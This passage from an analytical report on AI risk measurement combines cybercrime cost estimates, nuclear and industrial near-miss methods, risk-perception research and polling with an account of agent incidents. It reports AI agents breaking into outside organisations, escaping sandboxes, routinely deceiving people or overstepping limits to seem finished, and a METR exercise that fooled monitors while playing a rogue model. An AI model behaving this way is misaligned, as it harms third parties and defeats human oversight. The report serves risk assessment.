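| Losses and repair costs for organisations | about $200 billion | A British government survey of businesses, scaled up to the world |
| Other spending on defence | about $100 billion | Half of estimated world spending on cybersecurity |

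The total is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

The interval is wide because the scaling involves several guesses. The British survey asked businesses what their most disruptive incident had cost. The average was about $726, counting businesses with no losses. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled this to allow for other incidents, then multiplied it by 1.4 million businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by about 32 to go from Britain to the world. The American survey covered six crimes, which made up about 30 per cent of individuals' cybercrime complaints to the FBI in 2019 but 14 per cent in 2024. The $200 billion for individuals comes from dividing by 30 per cent, and dividing by 14 per cent would more than double it.

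If AI increased cybercrime by 20 per cent, it would add about $100 billion a year, an amount that some companies' safety policies have treated as catastrophic. Yet the new total of $600 billion would be well inside the uncertainty range for the current total. A rise of only 0.2 per cent would reach the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty is "too large to detect incremental changes caused by AI".

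Repeating the same survey every year would help, because many of its errors would stay the same and cancel out when years are compared. But the British survey got its cost figures from fewer than 80 large businesses, so including one giant employer could move the average.

Even a clear rise in recorded harm wouldn't show that AI had caused it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that public records of software flaws don't usually note whether AI played a part in an attack. Attacks made without AI will also become harder to find as criminals build it into their work, leaving fewer to compare against. Defenders use AI too, so the total harm could stay level while AI helped with many more attacks and stopped just as many.

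Harm can be very large without any disasters on record. An extra $100 billion a year in losses, spread over millions of frauds and break-ins, would equal ten worms as costly as NotPetya, but no single event would stand out.

Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in who works in fraud. Some of these will be hard to interpret. The UN estimates that about 220,000 people in Myanmar and Cambodia may be held and forced to run online scams. AI might replace them, or it might make each worker more profitable and increase the demand for forced labour.

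### The safety record at Texas City

When disasters are too rare to count, people naturally count smaller accidents instead, as BP did at its refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a processing unit there overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. The explosion killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). At one point before the explosion, the control system showed 7.9 feet of liquid in the tower when the actual depth was 158 feet.

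The site's accident statistics were also misleading. *CSB*, an article in the workplace-safety magazine EHS Today, reports that contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent record on personal injuries.

BP then set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had mainly used injury rates to measure process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. BP took improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable, which created "a false sense of confidence". Esso's good injury record had been just as misleading at Longford. BP also had some data directly relevant to the risk of a major accident, but apparently didn't understand or accept what they showed. The panel thought that staff probably under-reported near misses.

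The panel also warned that a long time without an accident can make one more likely because "people can forget to be afraid." Workers lose track of why a safeguard exists, lessons fade and managers get used to breaches of procedure. If that is right, quiet years can make people feel safer while increasing the danger.

### The accident triangle

The belief that small accidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who studied about 50,000 workplace incidents in the 1930s. He concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 incidents in which nobody was hurt. Safety managers draw this ratio as a triangle, and many assume that small and large accidents have the same causes, so that preventing small ones prevents large ones. Critics reply that nobody can check Heinrich's original data and that fatal accidents often happen without any lesser ones beforehand.

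*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) tested whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next, using data on more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012.

| Each extra incident in the previous year | Change in the odds of a fatal year | After allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
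| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 times | 1.37 times |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 1.10 times | No clear effect |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 times | No clear effect |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 times | 1.02 times |

Lesser incidents did predict deaths, but much of the link was due to mine size, since mines where people work more hours have more incidents of every kind. The triangle shape was also unreliable. Injuries that led to lost working days seemed to matter less for predicting deaths than injuries that didn't, and the expected order appeared only after Yorio and Moore regrouped the mines by total days lost.

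Ordinary injuries lost their predictive value once Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked and the other incidents, but events without injury kept a small effect. This makes sense, because the events that mines must report even if nobody is hurt include roof falls, floods and gas explosions, the kinds of failure that kill miners. It fits Hopkins's rule that precursors must belong to the hazard being assessed. For AI, the nearest equivalent of a roof fall may be an agent escaping a test environment.

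### Turning a near miss into a probability

Nuclear regulators go further and estimate how likely each near miss was to become a disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run its Accident Sequence Precursor Program since 1979. According to the NRC, staff review reports of events at power plants and estimate the chance that further failures would have led to severe damage to the reactor core. An event generally counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million.

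The calculation uses an event tree, which starts with a failure and splits at each safeguard into one branch for success and one for failure. In an invented example, a plant loses its outside power supply and has two emergency generators, each with a 1 in 50 chance of failing to start. If neither starts, there is a 1 in 20 chance that staff fail to restore power before the core overheats. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1 in 50,000 chance of core damage. If one generator was already out of service for repairs when the power went out, the chance is 1 in 1,000, which is 50 times higher. In both cases a generator starts and nobody is hurt, so a simple incident count would treat them as equal.

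*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers 165 event reports that plants filed in 2024. The staff dismissed 141 after an initial check and identified nine precursors among the rest, plus another from an inspection. From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. Because two of the 74 accounted for about 65 per cent of the total risk, the programme adds up the probabilities as well as counting events, and that total showed no significant trend over the decade. The programme also gives early warning of particular problems. Sixteen precursors in the latest three years involved emergency generators, which equals the record.

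The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* reports that only 262 of 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005 were precursors, meaning they had a chance of core damage above one in a million. For three of them, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant, the chance was above one in ten.

### Could AI near misses be treated the same way?

AI companies now have plenty of near misses to study, including the agent incidents of 2026. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations using AI should make near misses easy to report, protect the people who report them, and treat the reports as data about the health of the whole system.

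Assigning probabilities to these events would be much harder than it is for reactors. Jackson and colleagues note that the nuclear method assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. AI systems work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Links between failures are also hard to account for, because the number of pairs that might be related grows from ten in a model with five uncertain quantities to 45 in a model with ten. Most current models of AI risk assume that the quantities are independent.

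That assumption is especially doubtful for agents. A broken generator doesn't weaken the second one, but an agent that has found a way around one safeguard may use the same skill on the next. Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure rates would then make a disaster look less likely than it is.

The method could still work for narrower harms. Suppose an agent gets into a company's customer database but deletes nothing. The company can list the other safeguards that would have had to fail before it lost the data for good, such as the software that blocks deletions, the alert to staff and the backups, and run drills to measure how often each one fails. Nobody has an agreed list of steps like this for a loss of human control, let alone failure rates for each. Jackson and colleagues describe one adaptation of the nuclear method that allows for this by placing AI risks in broad bands and writing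 down the assumptions.

A simpler measure would be the number of safeguards left when a near miss ended. An agent that a firewall stops at the first step is less worrying than one that gets past every automatic control before an employee happens to notice it. Incident reports seldom contain enough detail to tell these cases apart. Jackson and colleagues found that historical data often record that an incident happened but not which tools or abilities the AI system used.

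## How people judge danger from capability and harm figures

Psychologists have found that people judge a danger largely by features other than its probability, such as how new it is and whether it could kill many people at once. Few people who hear about a near miss, for example, work out how likely it was to become a disaster. These habits affect how people react to a capability curve, an incident count or a single alarming story.

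### Dread and the unknown

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports an online repeat of the study with 83 Americans. Some participants ranked the items by the risk of dying, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice the risk. Others scored benefits the same way. Everyone then rated each item on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it kills them one at a time or in large numbers.

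In both studies, the nine ratings reduced to two factors. "Dread" is high for dangers that could be catastrophic, are likely to kill and provoke gut-level fear. "Unknown" risk is high for dangers that are new, have delayed effects and are poorly understood by scientists and by the people exposed to them.

Participants in the later study gave nuclear power an average risk score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people every year. The order of the 30 items had barely changed since 1978, but dread had more influence than in 1978 and depended more on whether people choose the risk and can control it.

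AI wasn't on the list, but it probably scores high on both factors. It is new, its own developers don't fully understand it, and many of the people it could harm never chose to use it. A scam email written by a chatbot is a more familiar danger, and its victims lose money one at a time. If the theory is right, people will worry more about a runaway agent that did little damage than about frauds that cost billions.

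Slovic argued in the 1980s that people treat an accident as a signal of what may come. A train crash can kill dozens with little effect on how people view railways, while a small accident at a nuclear reactor can turn many people against nuclear power.

This reaction can be rational. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI companies' test environments have serious holes, and that an escape is five times as likely if they do. After one escape, that person should raise the estimate to about 36 per cent. A new model whose time horizon falls exactly on the trend line, however, gives people who follow the chart little reason to change their minds, because most of them expected it. A capability curve can therefore climb for years without any single point surprising them.

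An accident can also make a technology seem less mysterious. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared small surveys taken just before and just after the disaster. People dreaded nuclear power more afterwards, but they also thought its risks were better known and its consequences less severe.

### The affect heuristic

Very risky activities usually have large benefits, because societies tend to ban dangerous things that bring little benefit. Yet the more useful people think something is, the less risky they think it is. In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic found that this link between perceived risk and perceived benefit depended on whether people liked the thing in question.

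Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people judge both risks and benefits by consulting an overall good or bad feeling ("affect"). If feelings are a mental shortcut, people in a hurry should rely on them more. In the first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half, chosen at random, had 5.2 seconds for each rating while a clock ticked down on the screen.

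The results mostly fitted this prediction. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between students' risk and benefit ratings, where 0 means no link and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises. The average was −0.12 without a time limit and −0.37 with one. When the researchers instead correlated each student's ratings across items, the averages were −0.33 and −0.45, and the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

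In the second experiment, more than 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention benefits.

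This tendency had many exceptions. The texts changed the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 per cent of cases, stayed the same in 31 per cent and moved the opposite way in 23 per cent. Neither experiment measured feelings directly. A student who reasoned that a safe industry is probably well run, and therefore useful, would have given the same answers.

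Applied to AI, the theory predicts that people who already like the technology will see promise in a steep capability curve and assume the risk is low, while people who dislike it will see a threat and doubt the benefits.

### How a risk grows in the telling

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) described how public discussion can magnify or shrink a risk. News of an event passes through "stations" such as scientists, journalists, campaign groups, government agencies and friends. Each station drops some of the information, stresses other parts and adds an interpretation. The public response then has its own effects, such as new rules, lost sales, higher insurance costs and distrust of similar technologies.

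The main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The radiation it released will probably kill nobody, but the accident devastated the plant's operator and led to stricter rules for the whole industry. Discussion can also make a risk seem smaller, as with smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon gas in homes.

Kasperson and colleagues thought that a technical estimate that counts only deaths and damage leaves out real harms. They saw strong public reactions as responses that can correct such estimates, not as mistakes. However, their framework was not a tested theory, and they left open whether it could ever predict which events would cause an outcry.

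Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993), in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk*, ran two experiments with invented news stories. Readers rated a risk as greater when the story described a public meeting full of distrust and controversy, even though the information about the risk was the same. People's fear of an AI incident therefore probably depends partly on how the company behaves afterwards.

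### Rival readings of the METR chart

People have read METR's time-horizon chart in the two opposite ways that the affect heuristic predicts. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* that technology optimists used the chart to argue that human-level AI was close, while people worried about safety used it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. In January 2026 Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, of the venture capital firm Sequoia, called it the exponential curve to bet on. They extended the curve to predict that agents would reliably do a day of expert work by 2028 and a century of expert work by 2037.

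These readings don't prove that feelings were responsible. An investor and a safety campaigner could agree about the danger and still react differently, because the investor makes money if AI advances. If people are using the affect heuristic, those who find the chart exciting should also judge AI less dangerous. Testing that would require asking the same people how exciting they find the chart and how dangerous they think AI is.

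A critic who had built one of METR's tasks argued in 2026 that publishing the chart does more harm than good. The most widely read articles about it put no special emphasis on safety, and venture capitalists tend to copy one another, so the chart has probably brought more money into AI. AI companies and their investors receive the gains, while everyone else bears much of the harm from lost jobs and the risk of catastrophe. The critic also thought the public learns little from the chart because so many people use AI every day and can see what it does.

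The critic also compared the chart with Moore's law, Gordon Moore's forecast that computer chips would keep improving at a steady rate. Moore said in 2000 that it had become a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies that fell behind it lost ground to their rivals. The critic thinks METR's chart sets a similar pace for AI, and would prefer measurements that imply how AI ought to develop, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model.

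The critic thought the best counter-argument was that governments use the chart too and are probably more loyal to their citizens than companies are. METR has also relied on time horizons to judge whether particular models were safe, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Another reply is that METR published the chart in March 2025, after companies had released the models on it, so the chart can't have caused the trend it recorded. It also seems unlikely to have caused the later acceleration, since time horizons began growing faster in about 2024.

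The dates don't show whether the chart attracted extra money afterwards. Investors had many other reasons to back AI companies, including fast-growing use, and nobody has estimated how much they would have invested without the chart. The critic cites a handful of prominent articles and posts and admits they are not an unbiased sample, so the claim of net harm is unproven. But the examples show that a chart made to inform people about danger can reach a large audience as a reason to invest.

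### Training pauses and government orders

Companies and governments reacted to both capability results and incidents in 2026. Most of the dates below come from Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), which draws on reports by Axios, Fortune and others. The entry on Anthropic's pause comes from Kahn's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| 2026 | News | Type of evidence | Reaction |
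|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview had strong hacking skills | Capability | Anthropic held the model back |
| June | Someone claimed to have got round Mythos's safeguards | Capability and safeguards | The US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's top models |
| July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Incident | OpenAI paused training for two weeks |
| By 1 September | Anthropic found break-ins by its own models | Incident | Anthropic paused high-risk tests and some training |
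| 20 September | An OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox again | Incident | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 26 September |

Capability results led to limits on who could use a model, while incidents led companies to stop some of their own work. The difference could come from a bias towards vivid events or from ordinary engineering judgment. An escape shows that a safeguard has failed, which a high hacking score doesn't. In the September case, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, but training continued until someone halted it by hand two and a half hours later. That delay was a specific fault the company could fix during a pause.

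The June order followed a claim about safeguards and no known attack, so governments do not act only in response to harm. Five cases are also too few to establish a pattern. The incidents came after the capability results, when companies were already nervous about what their models could do.

Stories about the incidents spread much as Kasperson and colleagues described. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. That search produced the next story. After the outside investigators METR and Redwood Research reported on the Hugging Face attack, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' shared message board as several AI "civilizations". Critics said this distracted from OpenAI's responsibility. Kahn thought the metaphor was imprecise but helped people without technical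 training understand the event. The word could matter a good deal, because Kasperson and colleagues thought that adding or removing symbols might be the most powerful way to amplify a message.

OpenAI gave the investigators six days on site and limited what they could examine. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

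Politicians and officials responded differently. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, said publicly that a breach by OpenAI's agents had involved databases run by the national healthcare system. The Trump administration was reportedly asking other G20 countries at the start of September to support principles that discouraged new AI regulators, more than a month after the Hugging Face attack became public. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, based his warning to G20 finance officials on AI's capabilities rather than any one incident, saying that frontier AI could destabilise the financial system by making cyberattacks faster and cheaper.

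### What the polls recorded

If one vivid event outweighs a long series, American opinion should have turned sharply after July 2026. Several pollsters had asked similar questions over a longer period. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March survey, and Quinnipiac published another under the same title on 30 September. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) covers a poll that ended on 20 September. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covers a yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University, and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) tracks emotions about AI.

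| Pollster | Share of Americans who said | Earlier results | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Reuters and Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| Gallup and Bentley | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | Nearly 40% (published July 2026) |
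| Rutgers University | They are angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |

The clearest shift came before the incidents. Quinnipiac's figure rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026 and then hardly changed. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, but it published this only about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so most respondents had probably answered before it. Reuters' figure was the highest since the question was first asked in March, but the three-point rise could be due to chance, since each poll has a margin of error of about three points. The Rutgers figure could have risen at any time in almost two years.

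Capability news may not explain the earlier change either. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent in the year to March. In August 2025, Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that 67 per cent already expected AI to have consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control.

Quinnipiac asked about daily life, which a break-in at another company doesn't change for most people. Its September poll also found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. There is no earlier result for the survival question. The March poll found that 80 per cent were concerned about AI in general, so comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that concern had fallen.

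After a summer of stories about rogue agents, 52 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. The agent incidents evidently hadn't displaced older worries about misuse, but without an earlier figure, nobody can tell whether the share more worried about agents had risen.

Most of the polls that asked about the pace of AI also came after the incidents. Reuters found that 55 per cent thought slowing development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports a poll published in October in which 64 per cent held that view. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific advances. People can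 evidently expect large benefits from AI and still fear it. The affect heuristic makes this combination less likely but doesn't rule it out.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. This is the opposite of what the "unknown" factor might suggest. But people rated their own knowledge, and those who worry about AI may read more about it.

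Even a sharp turn in the September polls would have been hard to attribute to the incidents. A researcher had just left Anthropic over fears for humanity's future, 69 per cent of people had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, and the midterm election campaign was under way. Most importantly, the incidents followed years of news about AI improving, and they were themselves evidence of improvement, since agents had to be skilled hackers to break into Hugging Face.

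### Warnings against a real example

The consultancy Engagious came closer to a direct comparison when it tested messages about AI risk on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of "dial tests", in which people turn a dial to record their reactions as they listen. In late July, participants heard an argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

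For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and said that participants no longer regarded catastrophic risks as scaremongering. Most had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Low awareness may also help explain why national polls moved so little.

The groups were small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced an argument that AI makes people stupider, which had done badly, and added an acknowledgement that the risks sounded like science fiction. Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for regulation. Its result suggests that a concrete case persuades people better than the opinions of company bosses do, but it doesn't show that an incident persuades better than a capability curve.

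A proper test would randomly assign people to see METR's chart, an account of one incident, both or neither, and then ask everyone how risky and how beneficial AI is. If the affect heuristic applies, the chart should widen the gap between people who already like AI and people who don't. The incident account should raise dread among both. Responses from people who saw both the chart and the account would show whether years of capability news make an incident more alarming.

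## Reading the series together

Hacking is the danger with the fullest set of records: a capability series, a propensity series, incidents that AI companies found in their own logs, and an estimate of the damage from cybercrime. Each leaves out something that another covers.

### Four records of hacking

| Record | Recent movement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (AISI's hacking time horizon) | Doubling every 4.7 months, with the newest models above that trend | Whether anyone attacks, and how well targets defend themselves |
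| Propensity (Anthropic's sandbox test) | Down from 39 to 3.1 per cent of scenarios between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 | How often people run the model, and whether it suspected a test |
| Incidents that companies found (OpenAI's notices) | From a handful of affected organisations in July 2026 to more than 100 by October | How much happened before anyone searched |
| Public harm (GovAI's estimate of cybercrime) | About $500 billion a year, give or take several hundred billion | Any effect of AI smaller than that uncertainty |

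On its own, the first row suggests that the danger is growing fast, and the second that it is shrinking. The third looks like an explosion in the summer of 2026, and the fourth shows no change.

Together, the rows support a less dramatic account, in which models have become skilled hackers but their break-ins have done very little damage compared with ordinary cybercrime. AISI found that models could do apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and in 2025 began to complete tasks that require ten years' experience. Agents broke into real companies in 2026, but wider searches explain much of the jump in known cases, and newer models attempted such break-ins less often in tests.

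Comparing the rows also reveals errors that no single row would. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, so neither could have mentioned it in a survey of cybercrime losses. Public harm figures therefore miss some break-ins. News-based counts also understate the number of incidents by combining them. One entry in the OECD's monitor, OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), covers the break-outs at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

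The rows don't match perfectly, because the propensity and incident records cover agents that misbehave without being asked, while most cybercrime is committed by people who intend it. For criminals' use of AI, a better second row would be the time an expert needs to get round a model's safeguards, and a better third row would be the number of attacks in which investigators found that AI had helped.

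### Checking one record against another

The records fit together because incidents come from a chain of quantities that multiply. An invented company follows its agents for two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which an agent could break into something | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times |
| Share of runs in which it tries | 1% | 0.2% | one-fifth |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 2% | 4% | 2 times |
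| Actual break-ins | 200 | 800 | 4 times |
| Share of break-ins that the company finds | 10% | 50% | 5 times |
| Recorded break-ins | 20 | 400 | 20 times |

Propensity fell by 80 per cent, and recorded break-ins rose 20-fold. The true rise was fourfold, a figure that neither series gives.

With all the rows, the company can calculate total break-ins either by multiplying the number of runs by the rates of attempt and success, or by dividing recorded break-ins by the share it finds. Both methods give 800 in the second year. If the second had given 3,200, at least one figure would have to be wrong. The 0.2 per cent rate would be an obvious one to check, because agents may behave worse in real use than in tests. If every other figure in the table were right, the true rate would be 0.8 per cent.

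No AI company publishes all of these rows, so outsiders usually have to interpret two or three lines moving in different directions.

### What different combinations justify

Rising capability and flat harm don't justify dismissing the danger or predicting a sudden disaster, though people use them to argue for both. They do show that the new ability hasn't yet caused enough damage to move the harm figure, but an extra $100 billion a year could go unnoticed in GovAI's estimate. Harm may be flat because defences are keeping up, because few criminals are trying, or because criminals need time to learn the new tools. Counting attempted attacks would help to separate these explanations. If attempts rise while the share that succeed falls, defences are probably working. If attempts are flat, the flat harm is reassuring only until more people try. To judge the delay, researchers would need to record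 the time between a model gaining an ability and the first observed criminal use of it.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) examined 9,821 annual reports from British listed companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025, but only seven reports disclosed any harm. As with the American filings, neither figure is much of a guide to danger. Only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports contained anything substantive about AI risk, and the share that mentioned using AI rose from 13.8 to 45.2 per cent over the same years.

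When recorded incidents jump after a wider search, the new total is only a minimum for the number that had already happened. Counting incidents by the date they occurred, with every period searched the same way, would show whether they had also become more frequent.

Two separate searches can also be used to estimate how many cases both missed, as biologists do when they count fish in a lake. OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations, and the forensics start-up Asymmetric Security found traces of OpenAI's agents on 55 websites. If 50 of those 55 belonged to organisations on OpenAI's list, the list would be about 91 per cent complete, and the true total would be around 110. If only 11 did, the list would be 20 per cent complete, and the total would be around 500. The method assumes that the searches are independent. If both tend to find the most obvious cases, the true total is higher than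 the estimate.

When a model's propensity to misbehave falls while its use rises, we can trust a single run more, but we can't conclude that there is less misbehaviour in total. That would require knowing the number of runs in which the agent had a real opportunity to misbehave, and this figure is missing.

The fall in the published rate also needs checking. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* asks whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. If a developer trains a model not to do what its monitors caught, the model may behave better, or it may misbehave where the monitors don't look. The published rate falls in both cases. A test never used in training, or a search with a new detection method, would help tell the two cases apart.

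If capability, propensity, incidents and harm all rose together, that would be the best evidence of growing danger these records could provide, and it would justify strengthening defences before anyone had established the cause. Researchers could check whether AI had caused the extra harm by comparing crimes that AI helps with to crimes that it doesn't. If frauds that depend on convincing messages rose much faster than thefts of bank cards from wallets, AI would be a more likely explanation.

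### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 combined several kinds of evidence to assess whether AI agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how they used the models internally.

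METR first assessed the agents' abilities, using six benchmarks, the companies' accounts of what their agents did, and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and stealth.

METR then asked whether agents would attempt harmful actions. It relied on known incidents and the incentives that training creates, and gave little weight to propensity benchmarks. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to seem to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power.

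The last question was whether monitoring would stop a misbehaving model. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR thought it would be very hard for them to evade monitoring in the same way.

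METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. Benchmarks alone would have made the danger look worse because they don't measure stealth, and the incident record alone couldn't have shown what would happen if an agent tried something more ambitious. METR also expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

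The exercise has an advantage as a long-run record because its question can stay the same after every benchmark has saturated. METR ran a second round from August to October 2026. The exercise's disadvantage is that the answer is a judgment, based partly on evidence that outsiders can't see, and another team might judge differently.

### SaferAI's paired indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (SaferAI, 2025) proposes that companies weigh a model's abilities against its safeguards using thresholds they set in advance. A company first defines its risk tolerance, the level of risk it won't exceed. It then uses a risk model to turn that level into pairs of measurable thresholds. One threshold in each pair is for a key risk indicator, a proxy for the danger, such as the model's score on particular tasks. The other is for a key control indicator, a proxy for how well the safeguards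 work.

In an invented example, a company tolerates $50 million a year of expected damage from criminals who use its model. Using a risk model, it estimates that a model with a certain hacking score would lead to $1 billion of damage a year without safeguards, so the safeguards have to prevent 95 per cent of it. The next model scores higher, which raises the estimate to $5 billion and the share that safeguards have to prevent to 99 per cent. If they still prevent 95 per cent, expected damage is $250 million, five times the tolerance, even though the control indicator hasn't changed.

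A pair of indicators shows whether safeguards are good enough for this model, which neither indicator shows alone. The weak point is again the experts' guesses that link scores to damage.

Companies are a long way from working like this in public. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 developers, and the median score was 18 per cent. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among them would score 54 per cent. Many commitments were so vague that nobody could determine whether a company had kept them.

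### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, tracks models from 15 developers for risks from hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It gives models a capability score, a safety score and a Risk Index.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes the first results, from the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest Risk Index any model had reached rose by 31 per cent for hacking, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. Concordia publishes separate scores for capability and safety, so readers can see which of the two accounts for a rise. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but only about as safe.

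According to a May 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. An overall average would have obscured this difference.

The 2025 results also rated the GPT and Claude families as consistently low-risk in all four areas, yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents carried out the break-ins that became public in 2026. The agents used newer models than those in Concordia's first report, so the ratings may have been right at the time. They may still be right as a comparison between developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic searched their own records and most other developers have published no such search. The rate of break-ins per 100,000 comparable test runs would show which families behave best, if every developer searched equally hard.

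### The Future of Life Institute's company grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies instead of models. The July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Staff collect public evidence and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know, using their own weights. The institute averages the grades within each domain, then across domains.

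Anthropic scored highest, at 2.66, a C+ on a scale where an A is 4.0. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index mostly measures what companies do about risk, so it is closer to a control indicator than to a measure of danger. If every company rose by one grade while its models became ten times better at hacking, the danger could still grow.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. The outside experts decide the grades, but the institute chooses the indicators, including whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A company that disagrees with that policy can therefore lose marks even if its safeguards are good.

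### What a series needs to last for decades

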